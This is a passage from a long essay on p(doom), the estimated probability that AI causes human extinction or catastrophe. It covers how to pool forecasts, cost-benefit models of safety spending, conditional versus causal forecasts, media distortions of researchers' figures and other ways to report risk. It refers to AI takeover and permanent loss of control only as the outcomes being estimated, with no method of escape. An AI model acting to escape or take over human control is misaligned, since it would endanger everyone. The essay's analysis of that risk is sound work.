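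The essay also assumes that catastrophe requires every step in a chain to happen, and the writer accepts that the conclusion depends on this. Its literature search found 11 models with explicit probabilities, but these were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. If there are several routes to losing control of AI, a low probability for one step makes only one route unlikely, and the results would lean less towards low risks.

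The choice between median and mean depends on the purpose. The median, 5%, suits a reporter describing a typical AI researcher's answer, preferably alongside the range, since some answers were above 70%. The mean, 16%, is better for someone who considers each researcher equally likely to be right and wants to weigh a precaution against the expected harm.

The geometric mean of odds is more suitable for pooling forecasters of similar skill who each have some independent evidence, as long as nobody has answered 0% or 100%. An analyst might also use both means, combining experts' estimates of each step with the geometric mean of odds, then taking an ordinary mean over the remaining uncertainty about how the world works. The whole distribution is more useful than any average for deciding what to investigate next, provided it reflects uncertainty about the world and not just recombined opinions.

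## Which decisions the number can and cannot guide

A government that hears 5% and a government that hears 16% are equally unready to spend money on AI safety, because neither knows how far the spending would lower the risk. In expected-value reasoning, a safety measure is worth its cost when

reduction in risk × loss if the catastrophe happens > cost

The total risk is not in this formula.

### What a measure changes

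Suppose two dangers would do equal harm. One has a 20% chance of happening, and $10 billion of research would lower that to 19.99%. The other has a 0.5% chance, and the same money would lower it to 0.3%. The second danger is one fortieth as likely as the first, but spending the money on it would prevent 20 times as much expected harm.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the rule to a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, and AI safety research, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume the package would lower the chance of one this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion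 people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Shulman and Thornley also put the total risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% for the decade, but they don't need that number to compare costs and benefits. A package that removed 0.1 percentage points of risk would be worth just as much if the total were 10%. The total matters only as an upper limit on how much risk a package can remove.

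The 0.1-point estimate is the weak point. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is closer to the truth. With their cautious values for everything else, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so people with very different overall probabilities could agree to fund it.

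People with nearly the same p(doom) can also have reason to fund different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates the figure from the chances that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that goals which start out right go wrong later and can't be corrected. Setting all four to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%, while setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% respectively gives 20%.

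Research that prevented every later failure would lower the first total by about 6 points and the second by about 10. Research that ensured the right goals at the start would lower the first by about 6 points and the second by 4.5. Someone with the first set of beliefs should therefore value the two equally, while someone with the second should value research on later failures more than twice as much.

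### When the total matters

Many measures probably remove a share of the risk rather than a fixed number of percentage points. If inspectors would catch one in ten dangerous AI systems before release, and each system is equally risky, they would lower a 0.1% risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 20% risk by 2 percentage points. The benefit is the share removed times the total risk times the loss, so it is 200 times as large for someone who believes the risk is 20% as for someone who believes it is 0.1%.

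The economist Charles Jones uses this assumption to estimate how much the United States should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers a single risk of extinction about ten years from now. He counts only people who are already alive and values an American life at $10 million. In his main case, no amount of money can remove more than half of the risk, and spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable part. The best share of GDP to spend each year, s, satisfies

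s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. With rough, cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%. Jones's full model accounts for each extra dollar buying less safety than the last, and gives much larger answers.

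| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

At a risk of 0.1%, even the first dollar spent on safety would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile. In the same model, a 20% risk would justify spending about 46% of GDP. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

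Even here, the best share of GDP to spend depends on how much of the risk people could remove, as well as on the total. If they could remove only a fifth of a 1% risk, the best share would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and thinks half of it is removable should therefore spend more than someone who puts it at 1% and thinks only a fifth is. Jones also ran the model 10 million times, varying the risk from 0 to 2% along with most of the other inputs. The average best share was 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero.

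### Why a higher risk may not make safety more valuable

Many people who worry about extinction care mostly about the generations that might follow us. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that these people don't necessarily have more reason to value safety if they think the risk is high.

His simplest model, which comes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

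V = v × (1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth nearly 1,000.

Now imagine a measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving secures the value of this century and the chance of everything after it, which together are worth v + V, or v / r. The measure is therefore worth

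f × r × (v / r) = f × v

Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. Halving the higher risk removes more danger, but the people it saves probably have less of a future ahead of them, so the two effects cancel out. By contrast, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher, falling from half a century at 2% to a twentieth of a century at 20%.

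The result changes if the risk will fall later. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk only for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

If the danger lasts N centuries and the future after it is worth S, a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

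f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The table applies this formula to a measure that removes a tenth of this century's risk. It assumes that the risk eventually drops to 0.1% per century, which makes S about 999 centuries.

| How long the danger lasts | Value if the risk is now 2% | Value if the risk is now 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 2.0 centuries | 16 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 1.7 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
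| 20 centuries | 1.4 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.8 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

The pessimist should value the measure eight times as highly as the optimist if the danger will pass within two centuries, but less highly than the optimist if it will last for 20 centuries.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser and more united, but several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people. Uniting the world would therefore multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most 20, which is far too little to explain the necessary fall in risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will buy more safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that each country would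 prefer to let the others pay for safety.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger. This omission matters a lot for p(doom) because some people expect superintelligence either to kill everyone soon after it arrives or to protect humanity from most other hazards. On their view, the dangerous period may last only a few decades, and a high p(doom) is a strong reason to value safety. Thorstad's argument also does little to challenge Jones, who gives no weight to later generations.

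### Forecasts that depend on the response

In Jones's main case, a person could truthfully report the risk as either 1%, which humanity faces if nobody spends anything to reduce it, or 0.67%, which remains after the best amount of spending. A government that mistook 0.67% for the risk without any spending would spend about 11.5% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

The mistake can be much worse when the response is very effective. The reader who compared AI with asteroids pointed out that if people were certain they could deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be about zero. Cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would bring the danger back.

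Publishing a forecast can also change the risk. Suppose a government will regulate AI strictly if a trusted forecaster puts p(doom) above 5%, and will otherwise do nothing. The risk is 20% without regulation and 2% with it. Any figure the forecaster publishes will then be wrong, because a figure above 5% leads to regulation and lowers the risk to 2%, while a figure of 5% or less leaves it at 20%.

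A more gradual response would leave her one correct answer. If the government lowered the risk by one point for every point she published, a forecast of 10% would be correct, because it would lead the government to cut the risk from 20% to 10%. But she can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, 20% without regulation and 2% with it. Both remain correct whatever the government decides.

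### Predicting one's own choice

Some philosophers think that the government in this example couldn't even assign a probability to regulating while it was deciding whether to do so. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) describes an argument for this view by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, which relies on the link between credences and bets. Suppose a diner choosing between red and white wine can buy a bet that pays $100 if she orders red. Unless she badly wants white, she will pay almost any price below $100 and then order red. The price she will pay depends on how much she values the wine and the prize, so it can't measure how likely she thought she was to order red. Spohn and Levi add that such a probability would be useless to her anyway, because guessing which wine she will order doesn't help her compare them.

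Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects their conclusion. Even while she is choosing, the diner can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. He also points out that a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choices would extend to events that depend on those choices. A man who is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, could not assign a probability to her worrying. By the same reasoning, a government deciding whether to regulate AI could have no p(doom), because the risk depends on its decision. Hájek finds such consequences implausible, though he grants that defenders of the view could accept them.

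*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a more modest claim, that even an observer with full information can't always predict what a free agent will do. For example, the agent might hear the prediction and do the opposite, much as the government in the earlier example makes any published forecast wrong.

The government can decide without settling this dispute, because it needs to know the risk under each of its options, not how likely it is to choose each one. Most people can't control what governments do, so someone deciding how much to save for retirement has to guess whether governments will regulate AI and whether regulation will work. For that person, the right number is a p(doom) that includes governments' likely response.

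### Yudkowsky's advice

Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, wishes people would stop quoting p(doom) to one another, and he compares its social role to that of an astrological sign. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on LessWrong, reprints his reasons. The most important one for decisions is that a useful probability of doom has to be conditional on what people do. He also thinks that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how the world works, that most people have too little training in calibration to give a meaningful number, and that forcing a vague intuition into a number may damage the intuition.

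He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter answered that if AGI needs far larger systems than today's, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If AGI is cheap and easy to build, the commenter feared that no policy would be enough. This answer is more useful to a government than a percentage because it includes a proposal and the main assumption behind it.

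Other commenters objected that the question doesn't specify whether the policy belongs to one government, many governments or the AI companies. It also treats prevention as all or nothing, so people who agree that a treaty would leave a 10% risk might disagree about whether the treaty is enough. A defender compared the question to asking how to fix a door. People answer that the hinge needs replacing, and nobody insists on hearing the odds that a new one will work. A critic replied that doors are much easier to fix than the future. In 1920 or 1945, no policy could have guaranteed that Germany wouldn't invade France in the next 50 years, and a more sensible question would have been which policies best supported peace.

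The critic is right that choosing between imperfect policies requires some idea of how well each would work. A commenter who defended giving an overall probability of AI takeover still found conditional probabilities more valuable in practice. These give the chance of a bad outcome depending on how hard AI turns out to be to align and what people do to reduce the risk. Using them meets Yudkowsky's main objection without giving up probabilities.

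### Conditional and causal forecasts

A forecast that is conditional on an action may be a poor guide to whether to take it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses the example of someone in 2025 asking whether the American economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections. The answer might be yes, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then continue. It wouldn't follow that voting for Democrats harms the economy, because a conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome in the cases where the condition comes true, while a causal forecast gives the effect of making it come true.

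The difference could be large for AI policy. Governments may be more likely to sign a treaty limiting AI after frightening accidents, which are more common if AI is hard to control. The figures below are invented.

| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is how things are | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that governments sign a treaty | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of extinction with a treaty | 20% | 1% |
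| Risk of extinction without one | 40% | 2% |

The treaty halves the risk in both columns. But the correct conditional forecasts are an 18% chance of extinction if governments sign it and a 9% chance if they don't, because AI is hard to control in most of the worlds with a treaty. The causal forecasts are 10.5% if governments are certain to sign and 21% if they are certain not to. Officials who relied on the conditional forecasts would reject a treaty that halves the risk.

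Prediction markets have trouble with causal questions because they can pay out only on events that people observe, and nobody observes what would have happened without the treaty. Alexander reports forecasting researchers' suggestion that AI systems could combine many conditional forecasts into a causal one. A system would forecast the outcome for every combination of relevant facts, then compare forecasts that differ only in whether the policy is adopted. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which would be an enormous amount of work for people but would only cost more money with AI. At least one company is already trying something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

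In the treaty example, this method would succeed if the forecaster knew to separate the two columns. But the most important fact about superhuman AI is how hard it will be to control, and nobody can look that up. AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game they can replay from a saved position after changing only one thing. This lets them see what the change caused, which is impossible with a real treaty.

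### Numbers that a government can defend

Even a well-estimated effect might not justify government action. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that companies and other private decision makers may find extinction forecasts helpful. Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard because governments can force people to obey. They think a core principle of liberal democracy is that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the public, and the forecaster has to supply that explanation.

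A policy needs stronger justification when it imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than on others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such restrictions would require the people and companies who benefit from these models to make a sacrifice for everyone else's safety, and a forecaster's guess of 10% is a poor reason to give them.

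Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about arguments that resemble Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything a believer gives up. Extinction can play the same role if we count everyone who might otherwise have lived. If extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives, a policy that lowered its probability by one in a billion would save 10,000 lives in expectation, and almost any sacrifice could seem worthwhile. Even without counting future generations, they note, a 1% risk to billions of people is enough to make stopping AI development look reasonable. A government that believed the risk was 1% when it was really 0.01% might therefore make an enormous mistake.

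Shulman and Thornley agree that no democracy would accept a policy built on the overwhelming value of future lives, since it could require high taxes and deep cuts to pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in risk. They avoid this problem by counting only what Americans would pay to lower their own risk of death. About 80% of the years of life their package would save belong to Americans alive today. Their argument therefore no longer resembles Pascal's wager, but officials would still have to defend the estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points.

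Another approach needs no estimate of the total risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who argues that the case against regulating AI for existential risk is overwhelming because the benefits of AI are certain and there is no consensus about the danger. The article replies that precaution in international law calls for cost-effective measures, which is different from weighing all the costs against all the benefits. A measure is cost-effective if it reaches a goal at the lowest cost. A government can use this standard to compare two ways of securing AI laboratories without a p(doom), but it still has to decide how secure they should be.

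The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that doing nothing also relies on an estimate. Someone who accepts the other figures in Shulman and Thornley's calculation but rejects their package as too expensive must believe that it would reduce the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if forecasts of extinction are so unreliable.

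Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for leaving people alone. It is a weaker reason to refuse to fund safety research, which restricts nobody's use of AI. The burden also looks less one-sided if AI companies are exposing the public to serious danger without its consent, though that is part of what the two sides dispute.

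Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader accepted this but also wanted the policies to work well if the risk is high. These requirements may conflict, because a policy mild enough for a negligible risk could be much too weak for a risk of 20%.

Officials should also ask how much evidence a forecaster has. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) points out that a figure of 25% may rest on plenty of evidence or on almost none. If it rests on almost none, a government has more reason to pay for research before taking drastic action.

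### What 0.1%, 2% and 20% would change

Estimates of 0.1%, 2% and 20% for the risk of a global catastrophe from AI this decade cover much of the disagreement between sceptics and worriers. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, each percentage point of risk removed is worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans. In this table, the share of risk that each measure removes is illustrative, as are most of the costs.

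| Decision | At 0.1% | At 2% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $10 billion to remove a tenth of the risk | Yes, worth $65 billion | Yes, worth $1.3 trillion | Yes, worth $13 trillion |
| Spend $400 billion to remove a tenth of the risk | No, worth $65 billion | Yes, worth $1.3 trillion | Yes, worth $13 trillion |
| Give up $20 trillion of growth to remove half of the risk | No, worth $0.3 trillion | No, worth $6.5 trillion | Yes, worth $65 trillion |
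| Choose between equally costly programmes that remove a tenth and a fifth | The second | The second | The second |
| Prepare for another pandemic like COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Save for retirement | As usual | As usual | Perhaps a little less |

The largest estimates of benefits are only a rough guide. Economists base the value of a life on what people pay to avoid very small risks, and $65 trillion is more than twice what the United States produces in a year.

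Shulman and Thornley expect AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion over the decade. If that spending would remove a tenth of the risk, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both approve it, so they need not settle p(doom) first. The $400 billion programme is worth its cost only if the risk is above about 0.6%, so that decision depends heavily on whether the true figure is 0.1% or 2%. The $20 trillion restriction breaks even at about 6%, so people who say 2% will disagree about it with people who say 20%.

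Pandemic preparation passes a cost-benefit test without any forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth about $32 billion a year, more than they expect the measures to cost.

Some people want a particular percentage to trigger action. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argued that the world should ban superintelligence by the date when AGI has a 10% chance of existing, rather than a 50% chance. He thought the 10% date was 2026. Expected-value reasoning supports acting well before a disaster is more likely than not. But a 10% chance of AGI is not a 10% chance of disaster. One reader also objected that the forecasts Colbourn relied on were about passing tests such as a school mathematics exam and a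 video game.

Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, put the chance of AGI in 2026 at no more than 10%, and the chance of doom if it came at no more than 10%. Together these imply at most a 1% chance of doom from AGI arriving that year. Because his estimate was much lower than Colbourn's, Abramovitch saw the problem as less urgent, but he still considered AI risk one of the most important things to work on.

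None of the three figures is enough to decide whether to launch a superhuman AI, because the decision also depends on the alternatives. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends an earlier model by Jones of how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. In the extended model, the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. The paper also considers pausing deployment to work on safety. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk, and a year of safety work could lower it to 5% or only to 19.9%. A company that knew only the 20% figure couldn't tell whether waiting would reduce the risk by 15 percentage points or by a tenth of a point.

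## What the number does in public debate and how else to report the risk

Most people encounter a p(doom) in a headline or broadcast, after someone has shortened it. Hubinger's figure shows what shortening can leave out, because his original statement is brief and public. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

### What goes missing in retelling

PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) covered the story the next day. A Wall Street Journal reporter paraphrased Hubinger as saying "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which presented one person's opinion as a shared one. Later in the interview, the presenter attributed a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, who had not put a number on the risk.

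L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, also credited Coxon and dropped the words "more than", so a lower limit became an estimate. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) described Hubinger as a former Anthropic employee, though it was Coxon who had resigned. The CBS News headline left out the deadline and attached the percentage to the words "could kill all humans". Read literally, the headline gives the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which may be much higher than the chance that it will.

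The Irish Times gave an earlier deadline, reporting a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030. The mistake probably comes from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", which sounds like Hubinger's "within the next decade" but means a date about six years earlier. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years amounts to about 4% by the summer of 2030. For the chance to reach 10% by that summer, the ten-year risk would have to be about 24%.

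Amodei's figure changed even more, because he had never defined the event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes his 10 to 25% as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". People might survive such a disaster. Fortune (2023) quotes him describing existential risk as "the extreme end" of his worries about AI becoming too autonomous to control, which suggests he also had milder outcomes in mind.

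Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as the chance that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and listed Amodei's range under that definition. Three months later, the head of Axios asked him on stage for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed future, so he was probably speaking loosely.

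Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* connected the number to job losses and security risks in its headline and to "AI dooming us all" in its text. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which normally defines its events very carefully, wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It linked to the Axios article, but Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor a deadline in the remarks printed there.

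The institute contrasted Amodei's 25% chance of a bad future with its experts' 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Part of that gap may exist because the two estimates cover different outcomes. For example, if extinction accounted for a fifth of the bad futures Amodei had in mind, his chance of extinction would be 5%.

### Calm or alarming

People can react in opposite ways to the same figure, even when it is quoted accurately. In 2023, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15%, which Fast Company called "quite calm-ish". The same article reported an average of 40% from a survey of AI engineers, and 15% looks low by comparison.

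Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute Yudkowsky founded, call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Axios makes a similar comparison with a hypothetical aircraft maker whose head of safety announces a one in ten chance that its next generation of planes will end in catastrophe.

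Axios suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. That explains why a researcher might give the number calmly, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else. Passengers would also want to get off a plane if its engineers had no idea whether it was safe.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high," but he was hopeful because he thought a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally against it.

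Many people also look for a motive behind the number. Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many saw it as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. David Sacks, who advises the US president on AI, has accused companies such as Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to influence regulation and raise money. The reporter on PBS News Hour pointed out that this accusation is harder to believe of Coxon, who had left the industry. But Hubinger, who gave the number, still worked in the industry.

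### The case against giving a percentage

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), software engineer Jake Gold argues that people who put a percentage on this risk borrow authority from fields that measure risks. He thinks most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic could study populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has anything comparable for extinction through AI.

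Gold accepts that technical people can use subjective probabilities to compare and update their beliefs, but he objects to announcing them to a public that may mistake them for measurements. He also notes that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than ten years of professional experience. This point is weaker because Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, gives a similar number and admits that it is a guess. More experience building AI also doesn't give anyone data on past extinctions.

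Apart from the term's ambiguity, Isaac King thinks in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that p(doom) has become a way to signal group membership. People worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses the term, some give a high number to show that they belong, and opponents dismiss them all as "doomers". People who gain or lose friends over the number they report have a reason to misreport it.

King notes that campaigners warned the world about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without centring their public case on probabilities. He suggests telling general audiences that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. Coxon's viral resignation post used almost the same words and gave no percentage. However, in Axios's view, the post became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it. His seniority may have mattered as much as his probability estimate.

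One commenter replied to King that believing AI might well kill everyone is a much stronger badge than using the term p(doom). Another feared that people would answer a plain warning by saying that every technology is risky and we are still here, and he couldn't see how to respond without probabilities. King agreed that probabilities are appropriate once the other person raises the question.

The economist and columnist Tim Harford asks what people want from a forecast. Some forecasts are small talk, like predicting the winner of a football tournament, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Only some are meant to improve a decision, and even an accurate forecast can fail to do that. Harford gives the example of a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or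 from laptops and game consoles.

A p(doom) can fail in the same way. Someone might correctly put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% and still not know whether to guard against engineered viruses or systems that escape human control. Hubinger named his main worry, self-improving superintelligence, but GDN Online notes that he didn't explain how it would kill people. Harford wonders whether exchanging these numbers starts serious conversations about AI or helps people avoid them.

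Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *Prophecy* (2026), thinks such forecasts do harm. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may become paralysed, or hand more power to those who promise safety. In her view, people create the future as well as predict it, and those who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions.

What happened after Coxon's resignation only partly supports her fear of paralysis. Within days, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all backed a slower pace of development, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. But Amodei, Altman and Musk run AI companies, and Véliz warns against companies that sell protection from risks they are increasing.

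Véliz also argues that forecasts vary so much because "we are clueless". She contrasts one group's forecast of 30.5% with another's of 0.38%, but the groups were answering different questions. The first forecast was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, and the second was for complete extinction by 2100. She adds that the lower forecasts are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgment about probability, though she doesn't give a number.

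### What words can hide

Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates, asks every guest for their p(doom). He accepts that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone's figure were between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests don't give a figure in that range. Some dispute the idea of such a probability, and others say something like 0.1%.

Shapira's best example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Shapira thinks these estimates made the debate much clearer, because the gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. Both men could have called the risk "worth taking seriously" without revealing that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 900.

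He estimates that the question yields about one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If exactly a third of guests fall outside the 10 to 90% range, learning whether a guest is inside it gives

−(1/3) × log₂(1/3) − (2/3) × log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

This modest claim is reasonable. It supports using p(doom) as an opening question, as Shapira does, but it doesn't justify printing the answer on its own. The Tegmark and Ball debate also doesn't show that their probabilities caused their views on policy. Someone who distrusts governments might oppose regulation for that reason and also find arguments for regulation, including arguments about doom, less convincing.

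Another defender of the term observes that many AI safety researchers seem cheerful and don't volunteer how bad they think things are. If asked about the risk, they call it "high", but a climate scientist might use the same word for a danger that almost everyone would survive. Asking for a number makes it harder for them to leave the listener with the wrong impression.

### Other ways to report a risk

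The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Confidence is rated from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

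The panel's 2021 report shows how this works for an extreme outcome. If greenhouse gas emissions are very high, the sea will likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. The panel also says it cannot rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough, and labels this statement "low confidence". Readers learn the event, the date, the assumed emissions and the quality of the evidence, even though the panel gives no probability for the worst case.

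A confidence rating would make p(doom) much more useful, because readers could tell a well-supported 10% from a guess. The likelihood words would help less. On the IPCC's scale, a 15% chance of human extinction is "unlikely" and a 9% chance is "very unlikely", and both terms sound more reassuring than they should. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.9% and one in a million, although the difference could decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

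The Doomsday Clock does not use probabilities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by researchers who had worked on the atomic bomb, introduced it in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight, where midnight stands for catastrophe. The Bulletin moved it back to 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War ended, and forward to 85 seconds in January 2026. The clock shows whether a group of experts thinks the danger is growing, and the experts publish a statement with their reasons and recommendations.

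Nobody can convert the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds to midnight into a chance of extinction or a date. The clock combines nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI in a single time, so readers need the Bulletin's accompanying statement to find out which has become worse. It didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over before the Bulletin could reset it. But few people mistake the clock for a measurement, which is an advantage over a percentage.

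A plain statement can be more specific than the clock. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. As Axios quotes it, the statement includes a condition and an outcome, and implies that more robust alignment would help, but it has no deadline. "Expect" suggests a probability above one half, while "could" is compatible with almost any number.

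Amodei now also prefers to describe two possible futures instead of giving a number for the risk. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that when CNN asked him about extinction in September 2026, he said a 10% chance sounds like "a roll of the dice". In his view, the risk is very low if the industry and the world cooperate to slow AI down, but it could be higher than 10% if they take the wrong path. He warned that going too slowly could also raise the risk by putting the technology in the wrong hands.

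His answer draws attention to the choices that matter, much like the pairs of conditional forecasts a government needs. But a listener can't tell whether "very low" means 3% or 0.003%, or how likely he thinks we are to take the right path, so an optimist and a pessimist could both agree with everything he said.

A summary of a detailed technical study can also mislead the public. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team traced how equipment failures and human errors could combine, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to the executive summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as falling meteors to kill 1,000 or more people, with a chance of roughly one in a million per year.

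A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was valuable but that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, partly because the summary did not fully convey the uncertainty or the consequences of an accident.

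Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident involved a small leak of cooling water and operator mistakes, two kinds of failure the full study had identified as important. The study's analysis of how accidents happen was therefore useful even though its headline comparison was not, and regulators later used its method much more. Someone who doubted the one-in-a-million figure could also check the calculations behind it, whereas most published p(doom) figures have none.

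| Format | Defined event and deadline | How likely | How good the evidence is | What people could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
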